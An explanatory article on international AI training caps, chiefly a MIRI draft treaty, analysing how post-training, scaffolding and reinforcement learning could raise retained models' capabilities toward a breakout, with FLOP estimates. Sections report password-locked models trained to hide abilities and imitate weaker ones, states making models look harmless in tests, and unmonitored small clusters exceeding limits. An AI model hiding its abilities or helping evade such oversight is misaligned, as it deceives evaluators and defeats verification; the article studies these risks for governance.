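# Breakout by post-training and scaffolding existing AI models under a training cap

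## What a training cap leaves in place

A training cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for international agreements on AI contain one, mostly because of fears that ever larger training runs will produce systems nobody can control. The cap forbids new runs above the limit, but the models from earlier runs still exist as files held by companies, governments, universities and private individuals, who can keep using the models and try to improve them. The worry is that a state or company could achieve what arms controllers call a breakout, by improving an existing model quickly enough to reach a capability the agreement forbids before anyone else can step in.

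No international cap of this kind is in force, so any claim about how one would work rests on draft texts and measurements of existing models. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for international oversight of AI, but the United States and China did not sign, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express.

### From pretraining to use

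A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program. The program combines the weights with the user's text to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights store what the model has learned, so a copy of them is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model.

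Take DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its weights began as random numbers. In pretraining, DeepSeek ran 14.8 trillion tokens of text through the model. At each token the model assigned probabilities to what might come next, and the training program shifted the weights slightly so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. Engineers measure the size of such a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, so the total comes to

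6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That agrees with the rounded figure of 3 × 10^24 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. It may be fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. It may also be reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning to turn V3's pretrained weights into DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total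 training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure and the one for V3 are both rounded, so the difference between them is a poor estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning, but pretraining clearly took the larger share.

Running a finished model is called inference. It needs only the prediction step, which takes about two operations for each weight in use, so a thousand-token answer from V3 or R1 takes roughly 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or one forty-billionth of the compute used in pretraining. Both are open-weight models, meaning that DeepSeek published their weights and anyone can download them. With enough hardware, anyone can also run them or train them further without repeating the pretraining, which is why weights matter so much once an agreement forbids large new runs.

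### Why the limit is in FLOP

A cap could in principle forbid capabilities directly, for instance by banning any model able to design a pathogen, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer this. But a developer learns what a model can do by testing it, which is possible only once the model exists. By then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

The best forecasting tools are scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to small training runs to predict a larger model's average error in guessing the next token. In a post explaining the draft's thresholds, MIRI points out that this error means nothing by itself. Researchers have to relate it to real abilities, which is notoriously hard. The curves also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, which they currently do not.

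A proposal that OpenAI made in November 2026 has part of the same difficulty. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with common benchmarks that include perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is another form of next-token error, so scaling laws can forecast it, but it still has to be translated into abilities, which is presumably why OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. A limit on perplexity alone might also miss improvements to retained models, because post-training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

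A FLOP count is cruder but easier to enforce. A developer can calculate the total before the run starts, as in the multiplication above, and large totals need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding. Existing rules use such counts to trigger duties rather than to forbid anything. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes obligations such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers above a threshold to report their runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no such rule came with an independent technical way to check the reported computation.

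Some treaty proposals go further and prohibit training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Those with a strict cap on training set it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and only the MIRI draft adds a strict cap on post-training. That draft is the most useful here because it at least tries to address what people might do to the models they already have.

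### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to administer the rules, and it sets three thresholds. The last column of the table shows how long each amount of computation would take on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025). The times for 10^22 and 10^24 come from Scher and colleagues, who assume low-precision arithmetic and chips busy half the time. The time for 10^23 is scaled from those.

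| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs prior approval and is subject to monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Prohibited | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, any training | Prohibited | 2 years |

Developers may do as they like below 10^22 FLOP. Above that threshold, they must submit their code and data before they start, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. The technical body can grant exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

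The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds it threefold, and MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. A reader of the post objected that the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 and California at 10^26, so regulators would hardly recognise a model at 10^24 as advanced. The reply was that the post had concentrated on the safety analysis. MIRI concedes that the limit is a bet that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for anyone to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

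That bet concerns a model trained from scratch under the cap. For a party that starts with a model already trained with 10^25 FLOP, the draft relies on a second bet, on the 10^23 FLOP limit for post-training. A run at that limit would add one per cent to the computation used to train the model, but it is much less clear how much it would add to the model's abilities.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such starting points in mid-2025, meaning models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 as of 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first. The draft lets all of them keep running. Developers had already published the weights of many, and the authors see no feasible way to stop people from using those models. They do think it is feasible to stop people from using post-training to make large modifications.

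By the draft's calculations, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could put 10^23 FLOP into an existing model in about ten weeks, at least if the model is small enough to train on sixteen chips. According to the draft, clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find. A ten-week run like this would reach the limit without using any monitored chips, and continuing past the limit would be a violation that nobody could directly see.

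Permission to keep running old models also depends on a judgement about how capable they are. The authors write that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence very much just by being in use. If somebody had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which they expect to be far more invasive. Their judgement covers the models of August 2025, and an agreement that took effect some years later would leave stronger models in use.

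Other designs leave models in place too. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group describe a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference, some with an approved model's weights built into the circuit. The older chips would gradually go out of service. Nobody can retrain weights that are part of a circuit, so this would eventually prevent retraining that has to be policed under a FLOP limit. Until the old chips are gone, though, anyone with a separate copy of the weights could still train it, and the new chips would provide fast inference on approved models.

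### Models from before the cap and models within it

A retained model is any model whose holder may keep and use the weights while a cap is in force. Some retained models will date from before the cap, and the strongest of these may have been trained with far more compute than it allows. GPT-4 and the other models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP exceed the MIRI limit by more than a factor of ten. No international inspector monitored their training, and no authority can recall weights that a developer has published.

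Models trained within the cap are much better documented. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft lets the technical body inspect the code and data, request copies of the model at intervals during training, and test the result. Oddly, the article on testing covers models that come out of declared training or post-training, so as worded it excludes a pre-cap model that nobody trains further, even though that model may well be more capable. The draft accounts for the fact that old models can change in practice by having the technical body watch for new prompting methods, since one of these could make an old AI perform much better on some critical measure.

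Models trained within the cap can still be capable. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent trend is faster. It pictured the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the earlier methods, which is the range of V3 and R1. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to prevent further gains after that. A developer can also train a small new model on the outputs of a larger, older one, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the older model's ability while keeping the new run under the limit.

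The holder of a retained model can improve its performance without new pretraining, regardless of when it was trained. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do this by changing the weights. Adding a scaffold, meaning software that gives the model tools, memory or a loop in which to work, leaves the weights unchanged, as does using more computation on each answer. A limit on training FLOP applies only to the methods that change the weights.

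### Breakout and the Iran deal

The vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear arms control. In 2015 Iran concluded an agreement with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which restricted its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and its stock of enriched uranium. The negotiators wanted to ensure that, if Iran decided to break the deal, it would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from the two to three months the US government had previously estimated. Within that year, inspectors would have to notice the violation and other governments would have to act.

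Breakout time runs from the start of the attempt until the prohibited capability is achieved. Warning time is the part that remains once others have noticed. If a breakout takes twelve months and inspectors discover it after five, the warning time is seven months. If they discover it after eleven, the warning time is one month. An agreement can therefore fail despite a long breakout time if detection is poor, or survive a fairly short one if detection is quick.

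Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, though the idea applies equally to lesser capabilities that an agreement might prohibit. They discuss breakout time mainly in terms of chips. They write that scrapping the existing chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but they decided that the world could keep its chips, given strong verification and the will to enforce the rules. In the Iranian comparison, chips correspond roughly to centrifuges because they set the pace of the work. Retained weights correspond to uranium that a country has already partly enriched, since the work that went into them doesn't have to be repeated. Proposals to destroy the most capable weights are meant to remove this head start.

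Unlike a stock of half-enriched uranium, which leaves less work to do but does not help to enrich the rest, a capable model can help to improve models by writing training code, running experiments, and producing practice problems for a successor. MIRI's post on the thresholds mentions anecdotal evidence that AIs were beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies. Better retained weights may therefore both reduce the remaining work and speed it up.

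An analyst who knew Iran's centrifuge capacity and the size of its enriched uranium stockpile could calculate a breakout time with some confidence. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI model, because the answer depends on how much retained weights shorten the path to a dangerous capability, which the FLOP count does not measure.

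## How to measure the capability still obtainable from fixed weights

Headroom is the capability that someone could still gain from a given set of weights without a new pretraining run. Measuring it requires choosing a task, a limit on further training and a limit on inference compute. Without these limits the term means little, because training the weights for long enough is in effect pretraining a new model. For the MIRI draft, the obvious training limit is its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

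Three scores on the chosen task then describe the model. The shown score is what it achieved in an actual test, with one particular prompt and one set of tools. The elicited score is the best anyone could get from the same weights by improving everything around them: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the inference compute. The trained score is the best anyone could get by also training the weights further, up to the limit. So

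headroom = trained score − shown score = (elicited − shown) + (trained − elicited).

Researchers call the difference between the elicited and shown scores the elicitation gap. Only the shown score is a measurement. The other two are maxima over everything anyone might try, so an experiment can raise an estimate of them but can't rule out a higher value.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

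Elicitation and further training are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translation, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. As they point out, this definition suits people who can only prompt a model. Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune it, and a very small amount of fine-tuning may bring out an ability that no known prompt does. Although this changes the weights, it would be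 odd to call the ability new.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell the two cases apart. They treat the model as a device for compressing the answers in a training set. An answer that the model considers likely takes few bits to encode, and a surprising one takes many. The researchers add up the bits for each answer just before the model trains on it, and then subtract what the same number of fresh answers would cost after training:

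excess description length = total bits during training − n × average bits per new answer afterwards,

where n is the number of examples. The result is the amount of generally useful information that the model absorbed.

In a hypothetical example, a model is trained on a thousand yes-or-no questions and starts out guessing, with one bit of uncertainty per answer. If it already has the ability and only needs to be shown what the user wants, it may be almost certain of every answer after ten examples, and the excess is about ten bits. If it has to learn the subject, and its uncertainty falls steadily to almost zero over the thousand questions, the excess is about 500 bits. If the answers are random, its uncertainty stays at one bit per answer during and after training, so the excess is zero. The model would get the same score on a test before training in all three cases, so an inspector may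 not be able to tell a latent ability from an absent one with such a test.

Experiments so far suggest that eliciting an ability takes very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95 per cent. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies excess description length to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It found that teaching an ability takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one to reach comparable performance, and that a single example was sometimes enough for elicitation.

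A limit on post-training compute can therefore do something about teaching, but almost nothing about elicitation.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a coding test. There is no obvious way to say which matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. Take a model trained with compute C, and let C′ be the compute that an otherwise similar model would need to reach the same score without the technique. Then

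compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have. The measure is useful for studying training caps because the caps also limit training compute. If a technique has a gain of 10 on some task, a model trained at the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP performs that task as well as an unimproved model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

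Davidson and colleagues collected published results rather than running experiments, and sorted the techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each type, with its costs relative to the original model.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other aids | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
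| Prompting | Chain of thought, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

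Most of the surveyed techniques scored above 5, and some scored above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a retained model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent is 10^23 FLOP, which is the post-training ceiling in the MIRI draft, so most of these techniques would fit under it. Fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific text required 10 per cent, which would be ten times the ceiling.

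Many of the figures are lower bounds because they come from comparing a small model that has the technique with a larger one that lacks it. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3, though its base model took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. The technique's gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Where no such pair exists, the authors use a scaling curve. They assume that the score rises by the same number of points every time training compute grows by the same factor. If multiplying compute by R adds D points, and the technique adds d points, then

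compute-equivalent gain = R^(d/D).

One example is a verifier for mathematics problems. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right, but OpenAI researchers had people check every step of the reasoning in the training examples. This raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute solved 72 per cent of problems, compared with 52 per cent for the smaller model. Interpolating on a log scale, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

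Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in the benchmark scores because the formula is exponential. For the LATS agent on a question-answering benchmark, Davidson and colleagues based the curve on only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they assumed were a factor of ten apart in compute. The two models' scores differed by 15 points, and LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points, so the formula gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Had the two models differed by 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the figure very uncertain. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on mathematics problems, their curve gives a gain of 1.2 million, which they rightly don't believe.

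### Measurements since 2023

The survey's list of techniques is now mostly of historical interest. Chain of thought and instruction fine-tuning have long been standard in model development, so applying them to a current model would not produce the gains in the table.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same measure to estimate how much pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. On graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems, it would have needed on the order of ten times as much. That is within the range of the 2023 survey, but GPT-4o already had the standard post-training of its day, so this gain came on top of the gain from that post-training. The comparison also mixes two of the three scores, because o1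 had both further training, by reinforcement learning, and more inference compute per answer.

Evidence on the pace of improvement is weaker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic that post-training enhancements give a further threefold gain in efficiency each year, which would compound to 27-fold over three years. That figure should be used cautiously, because it is a company's rough judgement about a period of open research and heavy investment, and an agreement like MIRI's would restrict the research. It does suggest that any estimate of headroom should be dated, since headroom can grow as methods improve.

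### Where the measure misleads

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to a task. Toolformer had a gain above 20 on arithmetic but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, which its training directly targeted, but none on many standard language benchmarks. More pretraining tends to improve a model broadly, so a gain of 10 on one benchmark is usually less useful than ten times the pretraining compute. This is only partly reassuring, because a party attempting a breakout may need just one narrow ability.

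Some very high figures also arise because extra pretraining barely helps with the task, which makes C′ enormous for any technique that does help. The ratio has no meaning if no bare model can do the task at all. This is true of many jobs for agents that browse the web and run programs, including many of the dangerous jobs.

The gains from separate techniques do not simply multiply when the techniques are combined. DeepMind added six improvements, one after another, to a version of its programming system AlphaCode with a billion weights. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7 per cent to 12.2, though three of the six steps slightly lowered it. A model with 300 million weights and all six improvements narrowly beat the unimproved larger model, which had used about six times as much compute, so the six techniques together helped about as much as a sixfold increase in compute. Davidson and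 colleagues suspect that returns generally diminish when techniques serve the same task, but they lacked the data to test this. They leave open whether the total gain has a ceiling.

The measured gain also depends on the starting model. The survey's estimate of about 9 for chain of thought on mathematics came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it was. The survey repeated the estimate with other models and mostly less mathematical tasks, and found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so no estimate was possible.

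Finally, the gain can depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C). An improved method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C, so any single figure gives the gain at only one level of compute. The paper is about pretraining methods, but the same problem arises after training. Larger models often benefit more from chain of thought, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A technique may therefore look useless when tested on a small model and still work on the strongest models that an agreement leaves in place.

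### Estimating how much a test misses

A more direct approach is to work hard to improve a model's results and measure how much the score changes. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this with several versions of GPT-4. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, system administration, research and question answering, and allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task.

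The raw pretrained version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent of the tasks with a simple scaffold that let it run commands. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30 per cent with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38 per cent, an increase that was not statistically significant.

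OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while METR's considerable further effort made little. An inspector who tested only the raw weights would have concluded that the agent was weak. It therefore matters which version of a retained model an evaluation covers, and whether the holder also has other versions.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to increase a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and gave reasons why it might have underestimated the gap. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. Dangerous tasks might also be less similar to those OpenAI had already optimised for. This caution proved justified later in 2024, when OpenAI released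 o1, which brought the tenfold gain that Epoch measured. METR's result was a fair estimate of what its techniques could add to GPT-4, but a government that had treated it as a general limit on post-training would have been wrong within a year.

METR also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model. The measured gain from the better tools would have been larger with either of those two as the baseline.

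More inference compute does not guarantee a better test either. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, which may reflect how the agents were built as much as what the weights can do. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, gave agents a budget of data labels. As the budget grew, the agents used more labels but a smaller share of the budget, and the experimenters tried changing the scaffold to make them use the rest.

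The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make this work more systematic with *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes a checklist requiring a proper baseline, a pilot study, a search for gross failures and the reporting of negative results. The protocol reports no gap measured by AISI, and it cites existing research for its statement that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would. It is more useful here for its suggestion to match the elicitation effort to the people one is worried about. They differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a state laboratory may gain a good deal of capability from weights that an amateur could barely improve.

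#### Hiding an ability and looking for it

In all these experiments, nobody knows the true elicited score, so nobody can say how much of the gap the testers closed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models with about seven billion weights. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the benchmark for full success.

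Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each with its own password. One pass over 500 demonstrations of a thousand tokens each would take about 10^17 FLOP on a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is one hundred-thousandth of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft.

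The results were worse without good demonstrations. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many answers the researchers used. They note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score attempts. In one version, the researchers ran fifty rounds, each time training the locked model on the best 64 of its 640 answers. This recovered most of the ability in writing and criticising code, but did badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

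So the method is least reliable where an agreement would need it most. Nobody can write demonstrations of a skill that no human expert has, and if a model almost never succeeds by chance, reinforcement learning has too few successes to reinforce. Artificial locks may also be easier to open than natural ones. The researchers had trained the hidden skill into the models shortly before hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small-scale version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations.

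The elicitation gap in current models may be modest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4 because developers now use so much reinforcement learning. The commenter suggests a rough bound on the gap, which assumes that with better elicitation a model could do as well on messier tasks as it does on the kinds of task it practised. This seems a sensible working assumption, but it is still a guess, and it leaves out whatever further training might add.

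### What an evaluation before an agreement can certify

Suppose governments want to test every strong model before an agreement begins, and to let its holder keep the weights only if the model falls short of some dangerous capability. A positive result is easy to interpret, because a model that performs the dangerous task in the test has the capability, and headroom hardly matters.

A negative result shows only that a particular team, with limited time, compute and techniques, failed to get the ability out of these weights. How strong this evidence is depends on the team. It should have access to the weights themselves, not just an interface like the one METR had to use, as well as demonstrations by real experts, freedom to fine-tune, and resources similar to those of the most capable party to the agreement. If a team with all of these fails, that is decent evidence that the model has no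 easily accessible ability of a kind that experts can demonstrate.

The test is weaker evidence if the model's owner wants it to miss capabilities. Under an agreement, a state would have reason to make its retained models look harmless, much as Volkswagen made its cars look clean in emissions tests. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study models deliberately built to resist fine-tuning, so their high recovery rates may not apply to such models.

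The trained score presents a more basic problem, because testers would have to carry out 10^23 FLOP of post-training to find out what it would add to a model. If the result is alarming, they will have created the model the agreement was meant to prevent. They could extrapolate from a smaller run, but that brings back the difficulties of fitting curves to benchmark scores. Even a full run would show only what one training recipe achieved.

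A certificate would also go out of date even if the weights stayed the same. New techniques can appear, as reasoning models did after METR's experiment. A weak retained model also has more room to improve when it can learn from stronger ones, and testing it in isolation would miss this. Microsoft researchers, for example, improved a model with 13 billion weights by fine-tuning it on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for an estimated gain of about ten.

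Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A buffer like this is reasonable for a company that can retest its models every few months. An agreement that let a state keep weights for a decade would need a much larger one, but there is no good basis yet for choosing its size because nobody has measured the combined effect of all post-training techniques.

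## Reinforcement learning on a retained model

Because reinforcement learning (RL) does not need demonstrations, it can in principle make a model more capable than the people training it. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek trained a model on 512 chips for a little over eight days and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A party with a retained model and enough chips could attempt something similar, so any estimate of breakout time depends on how much such a run would improve the model.

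### What happens in a training step

Developers have used several kinds of reward, including human ratings. The version behind the recent gains in mathematics and programming uses a program to check the answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did this. Each step of the run went as follows:

1. The training program picked 32 questions.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. It chose its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the answers differed.
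3. A checker gave each answer a reward of 1 if the final result was right and 0 if it was wrong. For programming tasks, the checker ran the code against a set of tests. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which the example below ignores.)
4. The training program compared each answer with the other answers to the same question.
5. It adjusted the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely, and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

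The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage. If r is the reward for an answer, then

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a much stronger effect on the weights. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

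This explains why RL has trouble getting started on very hard tasks, as Greenblatt and colleagues found in mathematics. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, about 98 per cent of its groups of 16 attempts will contain no success.

Two further terms in the calculation keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token, and the other penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for this second network, which saves a party with few chips a good deal of memory and computation.

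### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's pretrained weights, without showing the model any worked examples of long reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. A visible jump occurred at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

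R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, and then applied RL. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned on the whole set. A second round of RL then also rewarded answers people would prefer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which now covers R1, these preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

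The table compares both models with the finished version of V3, which already had its own post-training. The scores are percentages except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
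| Codeforces (rating in programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The large gains are in subjects where DeepSeek had thousands of questions and a quick, reliable way to check answers. Software repair improved much less, which Guo and colleagues attribute to having done little RL on such tasks because testing a repair takes so long. Leaked test questions probably explain only a small part of the gains. DeepSeek removed overlapping text from its training data, though it acknowledges that paraphrased questions may have slipped through. R1 also did far better than V3 (78.8 against 43.2 per cent) on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended.

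#### Does the run fit under 10^23 FLOP?

DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the later training of R1 took 41,000, and producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 would cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. To convert this into FLOP one also needs the utilisation, meaning the share of a chip's top speed that the run actually achieved, and Guo and colleagues don't report it. With a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second,

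147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × utilisation = 5.3 × 10^23 × utilisation.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the run uses 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. At 10 per cent, it uses about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. The run would reach the limit at 19 per cent utilisation.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. This seems to be a ratio of chip-hours, which implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million chip-hours. Pretraining used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so chip utilisation was about 34 per cent. If utilisation was the same during RL, the whole of R1, excluding V3's pretraining, would have used 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

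RL is usually much less efficient than that, because the chips spend most of their time writing answers one token at a time, and some sit idle until the longest answer is finished. Counting tokens gives a second estimate. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 512 answers make 5.3 million answers. For each weight in use, a token takes about two FLOP to write, two to compare with the reference copy and six to train on. With 37 billion weights in use and a generous average of 10,000 tokens per answer,

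5.3 million × 10,000 × 10 × 37 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

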